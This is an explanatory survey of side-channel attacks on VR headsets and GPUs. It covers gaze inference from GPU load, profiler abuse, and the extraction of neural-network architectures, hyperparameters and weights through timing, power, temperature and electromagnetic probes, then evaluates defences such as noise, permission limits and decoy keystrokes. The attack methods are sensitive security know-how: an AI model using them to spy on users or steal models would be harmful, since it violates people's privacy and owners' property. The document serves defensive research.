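Meta's *Use ovrgpuprofiler for GPU Profiling*, updated in October 2026, still describes the profiler as part of the headset's software, with one reading a second as its normal output. The instructions are for a developer using a connected computer and don't show whether an installed app can still start the profiler by itself, so it is uncertain whether Meta has closed the route that OVRWatcher used.

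According to Meta's *Monitor Performance with OVR Metrics Tool*, updated in June 2026, users have to enable some of the app's more detailed measurements from a connected computer. Basic figures, such as how busy the GPU is, don't require this step, but they may be revealing too. When Son and colleagues recorded overall GPU use on a HoloLens 2, three apps produced visibly different patterns. They didn't report an accuracy figure for that headset, so this is only a sign that the problem may extend beyond Meta's devices.

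### Where the wearer is looking

*EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) showed that GPU load can also reveal where a person is looking. The leak comes from foveated rendering. People see sharply across only about 6 degrees of their view, so a headset with an eye tracker can save work by drawing the area the wearer is looking at in full detail and the rest more coarsely. An object therefore takes more work to draw when the wearer looks straight at it than when it is off to one side.

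EyeSpy uses this difference to find where the user is looking without reading the eye tracker. The attacker's app moves an invisible, graphically demanding object across the view. The app's frames take longest when the object passes through the detailed area, so the object's position at that moment gives the position of the gaze. The app does this horizontally and vertically to get both coordinates. On the headsets tested, this gave about one estimate a second.

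The attack runs entirely inside the attacker's own app while the person is using it, so it avoids the limits on background apps but reveals only what the person looks at in that app. For example, a game could detect which advert or character held a player's attention, but not what the player read in another app afterwards.

The table gives the average error on each headset. For each participant, the researchers adjusted the software using only the other participants' data, so the results apply to people new to the system.

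| Headset | Participants | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Quest Pro | 15 | 4.36 degrees | 2.88 degrees |
| Varjo XR-4 | 6 | 3.98 degrees | 3.24 degrees |

For an object 1 m away, the Quest Pro errors are about 8 cm horizontally and 5 cm vertically. That is accurate enough to tell which of several well-spaced objects someone is looking at, but not to read typing reliably. Neighbouring keys on the first HoloLens's keyboard might be only about 2.9 degrees apart, and people can look at more than one key in a second.

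The accuracy of the estimates also varied widely. The standard deviation of the horizontal error on the Quest Pro was 5.89 degrees, larger than the average error, so many estimates must have been close to the true position while others were far off. An attacker could partly compensate by watching for objects that a person looked at repeatedly.

Maynard and colleagues compare their errors with the 2 to 3 degrees typical of eye trackers in VR headsets. The comparison is reasonable for the vertical errors but generous for the horizontal ones. A real eye tracker is also much faster. The one in the Varjo takes 200 readings a second, so it can follow quick eye movements that EyeSpy would miss.

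The low end of the paper's headline error range, 1.1 to 4.4 degrees, comes from a desktop computer rather than a headset. The researchers replayed recorded eye movements on it and simulated foveated rendering. The average errors were 3.50 degrees horizontally and 1.59 vertically at 120 frames per second, falling to 1.19 and 0.91 at 200. The two headsets ran at only about 70 frames per second, as Maynard and colleagues note in a poster on the same work. More frames give the attacker more measurements in each pass, so the attack could become more accurate if future headsets run faster.

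EyeSpy does seem to have detected the gaze itself. A program that always guessed "straight ahead" might also have a fairly small average error, because people often turn their heads towards whatever interests them, but its error shouldn't depend on the strength of foveated rendering. The best evidence is a test on the Quest Pro in which EyeSpy's horizontal error rose from 2.83 degrees at normal strength to 5.35 at half strength and 9.27 at a tenth, though the test involved only one additional participant.

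The scenes were simple. Quest Pro users looked around a street with plain buildings and one moving car, and Varjo users saw little more than a textured surface. In a busy game, explosions or crowds would change the GPU's load unpredictably and could hide the signal. The Quest Pro participants didn't seem to notice the attack. When asked whether they had seen any strange objects, they gave an average score of 4.6 out of 100 with the attack running and 0.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

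How much an attacker would gain depends on what the headset already allows. The Quest Pro requires the user's consent before an app can use foveated rendering that follows the eyes, and the Varjo gives apps gaze data anyway. The attack would matter most on a headset that hides the gaze from apps but still uses it to control the level of detail. Maynard and colleagues give Apple's Vision Pro as an example but didn't test it, so whether EyeSpy can get around a strict ban on gaze data on that headset is still an open question.

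The researchers informed Varjo and Meta before submitting the paper. Meta didn't reply, and Varjo considered the finding relevant but outside the threats it tries to prevent. Varjo's customers are mainly companies and research groups, which it advises to run only approved software on an isolated computer. That response is reasonable for a specialist headset whose users generally know that it records their eyes, but it would offer little reassurance to someone downloading a free game.

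## What GPU load and hardware emissions reveal about machine-learning models

A headset's graphics processor can run machine-learning models as well as draw scenes, and a running model creates its own load. On desktop computers and servers, researchers have used this kind of load to identify a model or work out the size of one of its layers. In two studies, researchers also recovered model parameters, but they did so by holding a probe close to the chip.

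### Four things an attacker might want

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. To calculate each output, a typical layer multiplies every input by a weight, a number fixed during training, and adds up the results. An attacker might be interested in four different things:

| Target | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The types of layers and how they connect | Ten layers that filter an image, then one that sorts it into a category |
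| Hyperparameters | The settings the developer chose | A layer with 128 outputs |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | 0.37, the weight between one input and one output |
| Data being processed | Whatever the model is working on | A camera image of the wearer's living room |

Researchers use the word "parameters" for different properties of a network. *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) says that a spy program can derive a network's "internal parameters", meaning the size of one layer. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameter extraction" to mean the extraction of weights. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) uses separate terms, "hyperparameter stealing" for the theft of layer types and settings and "parameter stealing" for the theft of learned values.

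Many developers start from a public architecture and train it on their own data, so an attacker who learns only the architecture may have learned something already public.

### Why load mostly reveals size

Suppose a layer receives a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. With 128 outputs, the layer needs 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications, and with 256 outputs it needs 200,704. The larger layer keeps the processor busy for longer and has twice as many weights to fetch from memory, so it slows down other programs for longer. The values of the weights don't affect this, because multiplying by 0.2 takes as long as multiplying by 0.9.

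Layers of different sizes can need the same amount of work. A layer with 392 inputs and 256 outputs also needs 100,352 multiplications. An attacker who knows only the total would need another clue to work out the layer's size, such as the size of the images the app uses.

This link between size and work also exists outside GPUs. *Cache Telepathy*, by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, uses the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of large blocks of the multiplications described above. The architecture determines the number and dimensions of these blocks, so an attacker who can detect them can narrow down the architecture.

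*DeepSteal* (2021) explains why weights had been harder to get this way. In some encryption software, a bit of the secret key decides which instruction runs next, so the timing can reveal that bit. But a neural network normally runs the same instructions whatever its weights are. One exception is software that saves time by skipping multiplications by zero. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of these attacks, describes one that used the time saved to predict which category a network had chosen.

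### One layer's size from GPU counters

Naghibijouybari and colleagues first presented their attack at a security conference in October 2018. According to their university, UC Riverside (2018), the attacker could extract the secret structure of a victim's neural network, such as the number of neurons in a layer. A neuron in an input layer is one of the numbers the network takes in.

The experiment covered a narrow case, in which two programs ran side by side on one Nvidia GPU. The victim program trained a simple neural network taken from a public set of test programs. The spy program did some work of its own and read the GPU's performance counters. It could read only its own counters, but competition with the victim for the GPU's resources changed the readings.

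The researchers varied the size of the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and recorded the counters ten times for each size. The best of three classifiers identified the size with an F1 score of 86.6%. They don't state how many sizes they tested. If each size was double the previous one, there were 11, and random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

The attack therefore recovered only one hyperparameter, the number of neurons in the input layer. It didn't recover the number or type of the other layers, their sizes or any weights. The size of the input layer is also one of the easiest hyperparameters to guess without an attack, because it often follows from the data. Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and believe the same principles would work on other models, but they didn't demonstrate this.

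All the published figures come from a GeForce GTX 745, a desktop graphics card. The researchers confirmed the same weakness on two more powerful Nvidia GPUs, the Tesla K40 and the Titan V, but gave no separate results for them. The spy program needed only ordinary user rights, but it had to run on the same GPU as the victim's program. On a cloud service, the attacker would first have to get the spy program onto the victim's machine, a problem the researchers left to other work.

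According to UC Riverside, Nvidia said it would publish a patch that let administrators deny ordinary programs access to the counters. This restriction made the original attack harder, and later researchers looked for signals that were still available.

### Programs that take turns on a GPU

In the main experiment, the spy and the victim used the GPU at the same time, which requires a special sharing mode. By default, Nvidia's GPUs switch rapidly between programs. A program can run slower after a switch because another program's data has pushed its own out of the fast memory. Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that the spy's counters still varied with the victim's model when the spy and victim took turns, but they gave no accuracy figure.

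Leaky DNN, an attack published in 2020, relied mainly on the delays that occur when a shared GPU switches between programs. Mohammadi and colleagues say it recovers architectural details and layer dimensions from these delays. An attacker who knew the type and dimensions of every layer could rebuild most of a model's design, but not its trained weights.

Leaky DNN also depended on Nvidia's profiling counters. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) write that newer GPUs often disable these counters or reserve them for administrators, which makes the attack less practical than it was in 2020.

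*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without counters. A spy program did a trivial task and measured how long it took. If the GPU gave another program a turn in the middle of the task, the extra time showed how long that turn had lasted. Over many turns, different models produced different patterns.

The researchers tried to identify which of 20 well-known image-recognition models a victim was training. Across three Nvidia gaming GPUs, the F1 score averaged 94.4%, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images the attacker had prepared with, and 94.0% with different images. This is good evidence that the pattern comes mainly from the model's architecture, not the training data.

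Like the classifiers that recognise apps, the software would mislabel any model outside its list. Other programs running on the GPU also made models harder to identify. The score averaged about 86% when the number of background programs was the same in preparation and in the attack. When the number differed, the average fell to 68%, and the worst result was 50%.

### Transformers, power and temperature

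Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate how strongly different parts of the input relate to one another. Some transformers have both encoder layers, which process the input, and decoder layers, which produce the output one word at a time.

Chaudhuri and colleagues inferred a transformer's number of layers and attention heads from a GPU's power use and temperature, which Nvidia's software reports to ordinary users. On a laptop GPU, power use rose in steps as a translation model produced a sentence. Each new word depends on all the words before it, so the decoder has more to process each time. Models with more layers used more power and produced more steps. An older type of image-recognition network used about the same power throughout, which suggests that the method suits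 transformers particularly well.

The main tests used an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers took seven readings a second for two minutes at a time while a model ran repeatedly. The table shows their results for models running alone.

| What the software identified | Number of options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads, in models the researchers built | 4 | 100% |
| Layers, in their models with 16 attention heads | 4 | 96.25% |
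| Family of a public language model | 4 | 89% on average |
| Attention heads, within the T5 family | 4 | 100% |
| Layers, within Meta's family | 2 | 100% |
| Family of a public image model | 4 | 84.75% on average |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. The Meta family had only two models, one with twice as many layers as the other, so random guessing would be right half the time. The four T5 models ranged from "small" to one with about three billion weights. Telling such different models apart is much easier than counting the layers of an unfamiliar one. Four of the eight language models belonged to T5, so if the family test used equal numbers of recordings from each model, a program that always answered "T5" would score 50%.

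Chaudhuri and colleagues trained their software to recognise known designs. They argue that this is realistic because the most popular public transformers use a small set of layer and head counts. This is reasonable for a company that runs a public model and keeps its choice secret, but it doesn't show that the attack would work on a new design with, say, 19 layers.

With one other program sharing the GPU, accuracy for hyperparameters was 92% for the Meta models and 87% for the T5 models. Adding a second or third program made only a small further difference. These results are strong, but they don't support the abstract's claim of 100% accuracy even when other programs share the GPU.

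In the threat model, the attacker rents one part of a GPU while the victim's model runs on another. Nvidia can give each customer separate memory and processing units, but the power and temperature sensors measure the whole chip. The researchers let the GPU cool to 28°C before each recording, which an attacker couldn't do on a busy server. They expect this limitation to matter less in practice, because a commercial service runs the same model continuously, so the temperature would settle.

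Nvidia told the researchers that customers with sensitive work should have these readings switched off, and that it was considering how much it could safely expose.

### Weights from a probe near the chip

Weights hardly affect how long a calculation takes, but they affect the electrical activity inside the chip. When a chip overwrites one stored number with another, some bits flip between 0 and 1. Replacing 0000 with 0001 flips one bit, while replacing 0000 with 1111 flips four. More flips use slightly more energy and give off slightly more electromagnetic radiation.

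An attacker who knows the network's inputs can use the chip's radiation to test guesses about a weight. A weight stored in eight bits has only 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker predicts how the radiation should vary across many inputs, then checks which prediction best matches the measurements. The differences are tiny and the chip does many other things at once, so the attacker needs a very large number of measurements.

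Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025), in *BarraCUDA*, used electromagnetic measurements to recover weights from real-world convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The networks ran on an "edge" GPU, a small GPU that runs models inside a device such as a camera or robot. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, add that the hardware came from Nvidia's Jetson range and that one of the networks was EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition model.

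BarraCUDA is therefore much more serious for a model's owner than any of the load-based attacks, but it requires much closer access. According to Horvath and colleagues in *Kraken*, which shares several authors with *BarraCUDA*, attacks of this kind require placing a probe right beside the chip and sometimes removing the heat sink. BarraCUDA also needed millions of measurements.

Kraken reduced that number and attacked a newer part of the GPU, the Tensor Cores. These specialised units process many numbers at once and do most of the multiplication in large models. They are harder to attack because the radiation from one calculation mixes with that from many others. Kraken exploited this by modelling a whole group of calculations that used the same weight, whereas earlier attacks had modelled only one.

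On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small circuit board, the method recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. The paper gives two different averages for the number of measurements, 300,000 and 100,000, both well below BarraCUDA's millions. The attacker had to choose the network's inputs so that each result depended on one unknown weight at a time. That is possible in the first layer of an image network, which works directly on the pixels. A language model first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers, so an attacker can choose the words but not the numbers.

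### Radiation from a metre away

Horvath and colleagues also picked up radiation from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop GPU, from 100 cm away and through glass. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Picking up this radiation does not amount to stealing the model.

Horvath and colleagues targeted one weight in each of three parts of the model and assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values for each. After two million measurements, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. Such high rankings are very unlikely to be luck, so the radiation does carry information about the weights at that distance. But the attack identified only one weight outright, even with most of the surrounding values already known, and the researchers agree that it isn't yet practical.

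An attacker may not need to steal every weight in a model. Many developers adapt a public model to their own task by training a small set of extra weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). An attacker could download the public model and steal only the extra weights. That would be a much smaller job, but still a large one. Adapting a single 2,048-by-2,048 block of weights at a common setting adds 32,768 numbers, more than 100 times as many as Kraken recovered at close range.

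The length of the model's answer was much easier to recover than its weights. Each word or word fragment that the model generated required another pass through the whole network, so an observer could count them from the radiation without recovering any weights.

### A whole design from an edge chip

TPUXtract also used a probe close to the chip, but targeted the hyperparameters. It attacked Google's Edge TPU, a chip built specifically to run neural networks, on a small computer called the Coral Dev Board. Google hadn't published the chip's internal design, so the attack had to treat it as a black box.

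A classifier trained on complete models can recognise only those models. Kurian and colleagues avoided this limit by identifying a network one layer at a time. They ran many possible versions of a layer on the same type of device as the victim's and compared the radiation from each with that from the victim's layer. The closest match gave the layer's type and settings. An unknown network usually consists of familiar kinds of layer, so the method can reconstruct a design the attacker has never seen.

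Across 18 real-world models, the method recovered an average of 99.91% of the hyperparameters, and it made no errors on 14 of them. The errors were small. In MobileNet V2, an image-recognition model with 308 hyperparameters, its only mistake was identifying a layer with 965 outputs as having 963.

The 99.91% figure doesn't cover every part of the architecture. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combined the outputs of two or more earlier layers. The radiation showed that such a layer was present, but not always which earlier layers fed into it. For one type, the researchers could identify the source layers by setting the weights of possible candidates to zero and measuring again, but doing this to a real victim's model would require an additional attack. This method didn't work for another type. In the main evaluation, they assumed the attacker would guess these connections correctly.

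The attack is slow but feasible. Each layer has 5,530 possible configurations, and checking them takes about three hours. A 28-layer model would take three and a half days, and the largest model in the test, with 242 layers, would take about a month. The attacker must also have physical access to the device, remove its fan and heat sink, and be able to run other models on it.

Even a perfect result would not reveal the weights, but it could help an attacker recover them, because attacks on weights commonly start from a known design. *No TPU Left Behind*, which proposes a defence for the same chip, assumes in its threat model that the attacker already has the hyperparameters.

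The Edge TPU can also leak the data it is processing. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an electromagnetic attack that recovers a model's input, and gives biometric features and medical images as examples of what such devices handle. Mohammadi and colleagues list similar attacks on reconfigurable chips, including one that reconstructed input images from power use without knowing the weights. Inputs may be the most worrying of the four targets for someone wearing a headset, because they could include images of the wearer's home, while the theft of weights mainly harms the company that trained the model.

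### How much applies to a headset

None of these model studies used a headset. OVRWatcher and the attack by Zhang and colleagues did, but they recovered what the wearer was doing, not the design of a model. Together, the studies make model recovery on a headset plausible but don't demonstrate it.

The table shows what an attacker would need on a headset to use each type of signal.

| Signal | Access in the model studies | Nearest equivalent on a headset |
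|---|---|---|
| GPU counters | A program on the same GPU | An app that can read counters while another app runs a model |
| Turns on the GPU | A program on the same GPU | An app that stays active in the background |
| Power and temperature | An account on the same GPU | An app that can read the headset's power use or temperature in detail |
| Radiation near the chip | A probe beside the chip, sometimes with the cooling removed | A headset that the attacker has opened |

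Shared GPUs and exposed counters are the clearest similarities. Apps on a headset compete for one graphics processor, just as the spy and victim did on a desktop. Naghibijouybari and colleagues also report similar leaks on integrated GPUs, which share a chip and memory with the main processor. One of their examples is Qualcomm's Adreno range, which Meta uses in its Quest headsets. But they gave no accuracy figures for Adreno and didn't report recovering any part of a neural network from an Adreno GPU. UC Riverside's announcement mentioned plans to test Android phones, whose hardware is much more like a headset's than a desktop's is.

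The attacks differ greatly in how often they take readings. In the TPUXtract recordings, a typical layer lasted about five to eight millionths of a second. Zhang and colleagues took 60 readings a second, and the Edge TPU could have run at least 2,000 such layers between one reading and the next. A headset's chip would run at a different speed, but the gap is so large that neither their app nor the slower OVRWatcher could have measured layers of that length separately.

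Infrequent readings can still capture a model's total load if the model runs for long enough. Energon needed only seven readings a second because the same transformer ran for two minutes. A headset might have a comparable workload if, for example, an app ran a model on every camera frame. The existing evidence suggests that recognising a known model this way is more likely to work than reconstructing an unknown one.

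Graphics work on a headset would make even that harder, because an attacker would have to separate the model's load from the constantly changing load of drawing the scene. The background programs in the Energon tests mostly did steady, repetitive calculations, so they are a poor guide to how well the attack would work during a game. The drop to 50% in the worst test by Kim and colleagues is more relevant, because it shows what can happen when the background load changes after the attacker trains the classifier.

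Kim and colleagues, like Naghibijouybari and colleagues before them, attacked models during training. Training repeats similar calculations for hours, which gives an attacker many chances to measure them. But a headset normally runs a model trained elsewhere. Each run may last only a few milliseconds, and the headset may run the model only when the wearer uses a particular feature.

The leakage also depends on the chip's design. Many mobile chips have a separate processor for neural networks, and a model that runs there may add little to the GPU's load. It would still use the shared memory, so it might slow other programs slightly, but the GPU studies don't show whether an attacker could learn anything useful from that. How GPUs divide their time between programs also varies by manufacturer. Leaky DNN and TIMESLICE-SANDWICH both relied on how Nvidia's GPUs switch between programs, so the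 same patterns may not appear on an Adreno GPU.

Like the Jetson and Coral boards used in the physical attacks, a headset is a small device that runs models and that an attacker can buy. The attacker could therefore be the headset's owner, trying to steal a model from the company that supplied the app, with as much time as the attack needed. But the chip might be harder to reach, because a headset packs it into a small case with cameras, batteries and cooling, whereas the silicon on the Jetson Orin Nano was already exposed. TPUXtract would also require a headset that let its owner run test models on the same processor as the victim's model.

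Radio signals escape from an intact headset, but the software Sun and colleagues tested on them had to distinguish only 15 apps. By comparison, recovering one eight-bit weight means choosing among 256 values, and even a small model has many thousands of weights.

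## Protecting passwords and restricting sensor and counter access

A defence can block an app's access to revealing data, make the data less useful, change how people log in, or catch an attacker afterwards. Passwords are the easiest secret to protect, because people can log in without typing anything on the headset. Speech, health and activity are harder to protect because they leak through data that apps need to function.

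### Permission prompts

A phone user can refuse to share their location with an app and usually still use it. An immersive app can't draw its scene without the user's head pose, so refusing to share it would make the app useless. If every app asked for permission, people would probably learn to approve the request without reading it.

Prompts make more sense for data that only some apps need. Android XR already asks before an app can track the eyes, face or hands. The Immersive Web group strongly recommends that browsers ask before revealing the distance between a user's pupils, because a site might use it to work out the user's age, race or gender. But a prompt does little to stop a malicious game that has a good reason to track the player's hands.

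Zhang and colleagues consider a similar permission for performance counters but doubt that users would understand what they were agreeing to. Few people would guess that an app's frame rate could reveal digits typed in another app.

### Access only for the app in use

A headset could give sensor data and counters only to the app the wearer is using, but this is harder than on a phone, where one app usually fills the display. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one mixed-reality app hangs virtual paintings on the wall while another puts a board game on the table. Both apps may need to respond when the wearer moves, so the headset can't simply block either one's access.

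Zhang and colleagues suggest using the wearer's gaze to decide which app is active. This might work for counters, because an app can do without them for a few seconds, but it would work badly for pose, because the paintings would stop responding correctly whenever the wearer looked at the game.

Apple avoids much of this problem for apps that share the view, because the system handles tracking for them.

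Zhang and colleagues argue that blocking counters completely would be impractical because some legitimate apps use them to adjust their graphics while running. Allowing access only to the app in use would stop background apps from reading them, but it wouldn't stop EyeSpy, an attack that infers gaze from inside the app in use. Removing the official counters also wouldn't hide every slowdown, because an app can time its own work with an ordinary clock.

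### Withholding movement during password entry

The headset could instead cut off other apps' motion data only while someone types. The Quest 2 did this for its controllers, but not for head movement when a game stayed visible behind the keyboard. Without head-movement data, the game's picture would no longer match the wearer's movements, which could cause discomfort. The simplest solution is to hide the game until the keyboard closes, a small interruption for a password that becomes more disruptive when someone types a long message.

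MDN's *XRSession*, a reference page for web developers, describes three visibility states in WebXR, the interface for immersive web pages. A page whose scene is hidden stops drawing and receives no controller input. A page with the user's full attention draws at the headset's normal refresh rate. In the third state, "visible-blurred", the scene may still be on display while the user attends to something else.

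The Immersive Web guidance on withholding the pose during password entry is incomplete, with only a "TODO" note where the restrictions for the "visible-blurred" state should be. WebXR is still more restricted than Ni and colleagues describe, but users depend on each browser to apply the guidance.

Cutting off motion data also requires the system to detect when someone is entering a secret. It can do this when the system keyboard is open, but may not be able to if an app draws its own keyboard or the wearer reads a card number aloud. Apple's defense of suspending a caller's avatar during typing has the same limit.

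### Restricting profilers to developers

Son and colleagues propose that the system let apps use Meta's profiler only in developer mode, and that Meta's store reject apps that use it without approval. They don't recommend removing the profiler, because developers rely on it.

This would protect people who never turn on developer mode. Meta requires developers to belong to a verified organisation, which should reduce the number of headsets in that mode.

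A narrower rule would let an installed app measure only its own GPU use and allow measurements of the whole GPU only from a connected computer that the user has approved. Developers could still find out what was slowing their apps down, but a game couldn't start the profiler and leave it running while the user opened other apps.

### Slower and noisier data

If an app must have the data, the headset can send it less often or make it less accurate. *Can Virtual Reality Protect Users from Keystroke Inference Attacks?* tests both defenses against its attack on the hand-tracking data behind a typist's avatar. The researchers either reduced the number of updates or added random errors to the height of the fingers, with the typical error set as a fraction of a key's width.

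| Hand-tracking data | Character errors | Word errors | Similarity to the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 60 updates a second | 4.7% | 14.2% | 87.4% |
| 15 updates a second | Not reported | 38% | Not reported |
| Noise of 0.3 key widths | 20.1% | 55.4% | 14.1% |
| Noise of 0.5 key widths | 26.6% | 71.4% | 0% |

The attack stopped working at six updates a second. The figures for unchanged data match one participant's, so the effect on other typists may differ.

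The smaller amount of noise makes a message hard to read, but it protects a short password less well. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all eight characters of a password right would fall from about 68% to 17%, and would still be about 8% with the larger amount of noise.

The avatar still seemed to type normally with the smaller amount of noise, but with the larger amount it appeared to type much too fast. If the headset adds the noise only to the copy of the data it sends to other people, the wearer's own virtual hands stay accurate, but malware on the headset can still read the original data. Adding the noise earlier also protects against the malware, but the wearer may no longer see their own typing correctly.

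Lowering the update rate helps less against attacks on virtual keyboards, because users aim slowly enough that 15 updates a second were enough for an attack in Rec Room. The Immersive Web group also notes that researchers have inferred touchscreen input from accelerometer readings taken only 20 times a second.

Head pose is the hardest signal to make less precise. If a headset rounded head direction to the nearest degree, keys 2.9 degrees apart would still mostly give different readings, and an object 1 m away would appear to jump in steps of about 1.7 cm as the wearer turned. The Immersive Web guidance therefore allows rounding and slower updates only where they don't cause discomfort. It suggests rounding the floor level to 1 cm and the edges of the play area to 5 cm, but these measures are meant to stop sites from recognising a device, not to hide typing.

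Son and colleagues suggest adding noise to the GPU load by drawing random, unobtrusive objects to disguise what an app is doing. They warn that this could slow the graphics. At 72 frames a second, one millisecond of extra drawing would use about 7% of the time available for each frame. The researchers didn't measure how much extra drawing the disguise would need.

Hiding an app's activity might take a lot of noise, because an attacker can average many readings. If the app's load were steady and the noise changed independently each second, averaging 30 readings would shrink the noise by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). Reporting fewer or less precise measurements would avoid the effect on graphics performance. Slower reporting isn't enough by itself, since one reading a second was enough to recognise apps.

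### Attackers who know about the defence

Noise often looks more effective than it is because researchers test it on an attacker who doesn't expect it. An attacker who knows about the noise can train a classifier on noisy data, try to remove the noise, or switch to a different signal. If a headset adds noise to eye-movement data, for example, the attacker can use head movements instead.

In *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality* (2026), Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on protecting headset motion data. Of these, 26 tested only attackers unaware of the defence, 11 tested only attackers who knew about it, and five tested both. The attackers who knew about the defence consistently did better. Early results can be misleading, as with Nair's "incognito mode", which a stronger model later defeated.

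Little of the work in the review concerns passwords. Of the 50 papers, 42 are about preventing an attacker from recognising a person, and a defence that hides someone's identity might leave their typing readable. It is also unclear how much the defences worsen the experience for users. Thirty of them act while someone is using the headset, but researchers had people try only ten of those.

### Moving the keys

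Many typing attacks depend on knowing where each key is. If the headset shuffles the keys, the attacker may still detect where someone pressed but won't know which character was there. This applies to attacks that use controller clicks, Wi-Fi reflections or infrared light, and to the motion-sensor attack by Wu and colleagues.

Shuffling the keys once per login still leaks a little information. If someone enters a six-digit passcode by pressing six different places on a shuffled number pad, the attacker learns that no digit repeats, which reduces the possibilities from 1,000,000 to 151,200 (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5). Ten guesses would still have only about a one in 15,000 chance of success. Shuffling after every press would also hide whether any digits repeat.

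The drawback is that people have to search for each key. This is tolerable for a short passcode on a number pad, but tedious for a long password and impractical for messages. Researchers have also tried curved keyboards and keyboards that move after each press. *VRSafe* criticises such designs for making typing harder and proposes keeping the normal QWERTY layout while adding false keystrokes.

### VRSafe's false keystrokes

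While someone enters a password, the VRSafe keyboard sometimes disables every key but one and prompts the user to press it. The attacker detects this press, but the keyboard doesn't add the character to the password. For example, someone whose password is "tiger" might press "tilgher". The extra characters change from one login to the next.

VRSafe chooses extra characters that plausibly follow the previous three, because a letter in the middle of a birth date, for example, would be easy to spot. A small neural network also estimates how random the typed string looks so far. If the string doesn't look random enough, the keyboard becomes more likely to add another character.

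VRSafe's designers tested the keyboard in simulations with leaked passwords. They assumed the attacker detected every key press correctly and then used password-guessing software to work out the real password. This is a demanding test, since most attacks on headset typing make some errors. The table shows results for passwords of 10 to 16 characters that mix two character types, such as letters and digits. A higher setting adds more false keystrokes. The percentages for extra movement come from the distances the designers report.

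| Randomness setting | Extra cursor movement | Passwords guessed within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 136% | 3% |
| 0.6, using only nearby keys for false keystrokes | 53% | 4% |
| 0.7 | 187% | 0% |

The designers recommend a setting between 0.4 and 0.6, but protection varies widely within that range. At 0.4, the attacker still gets most of the passwords. The best compromise in the table is 0.6 with nearby keys, which requires less movement than the ordinary 0.5 setting and lets the attacker guess about a tenth as many passwords. Movement distance doesn't account for the time people need to read each prompt and press the extra key.

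Most login pages allow far fewer than 1,000 attempts. The designers report a success rate of around 20% within ten guesses, and say an attacker typically needs ten times as many guesses to double the rate. But by that rule, the 40% in the table would shrink to about 10% within ten guesses, half the rate they report. VRSafe offers much less protection if the attacker has stolen an encrypted file and can test guesses without limit, because a string of 12 observed characters contains at most 4,096 possible passwords (2^12), which a computer could test very quickly.

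VRSafe's other component checks for attempts to use stolen passwords. After each successful login, the website's server records the string with the false characters and other guesses an attacker would probably make from it. If someone later tries to log in with one of these, the server can warn the user. With 20 recorded guesses per login, VRSafe detected 52% of attackers on their first attempt and 84% within ten attempts. With 100 recorded guesses, these figures rose to 72% and 96%.

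The designers expect few false alarms, because a user is unlikely to type all the extra characters by mistake. But the list also includes guesses that may closely resemble the real password, and the designers didn't measure how often an ordinary typing error would match one. The recorded guesses took up about 17.6 megabytes for one user's logins, so a service with a million users might need about 17.6 terabytes. Each website would also have to add the system to its own login process.

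Fifteen people tried VRSafe on a Meta Quest 2. Each entered two passwords normally and then eight with false keystrokes. Hand-tracking software detected an average of 10.5 key presses per password without the false keystrokes and 16.2 with them. Most participants averaged 40 to 60 seconds per password. Entry times with and without the false keystrokes differed significantly, mainly because people paused at the first one. Because the normal entries came first, practice may have hidden some of the extra time that VRSafe requires.

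Participants gave VRSafe an average usability score of 58.6 out of 100, below the 68 that researchers commonly treat as average for this questionnaire. Individual scores ranged from 25 to 90. The designers discarded three recordings because a participant had mistaken the false keystrokes for a bug. Some participants liked the added security, while others found typing in VR hard enough already.

The results support VRSafe for people with a particular need for security, but not as the default keyboard. The simulations left out key-press timing and attackers who observe several logins. Either could help an attacker identify the false characters, so researchers should test both before anyone relies on the design.

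### Passwords made of directions

In *Context or Digits?*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced the keyboard with six virtual places, each divided into ten directions. The user chooses one direction in each place, such as towards a particular tree, and repeats the six choices to log in. This gives one million possible passwords, the same as a six-digit PIN. Each direction also has a digit, so users who remember the digits can enter the password on a number pad.

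The researchers asked 66 people to log in at home over two to three weeks. Of these, 22 used directions, 22 used a PIN they had chosen and 22 used a random PIN. About a week after setting the password, 86% of the directions group remembered it, compared with 73% of each PIN group. A week later the figures were 95% and 77%. These differences are only three or four people, so the evidence that directions are easier to remember is encouraging but not conclusive.

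Entering directions correctly typically took 25.2 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for a chosen PIN. Yet nobody switched to the faster number pad, and the directions group rated their method as more efficient than people with chosen PINs rated theirs. Huang and colleagues suggest that people with PINs spent extra time trying to remember them and making failed attempts, which these times don't include.

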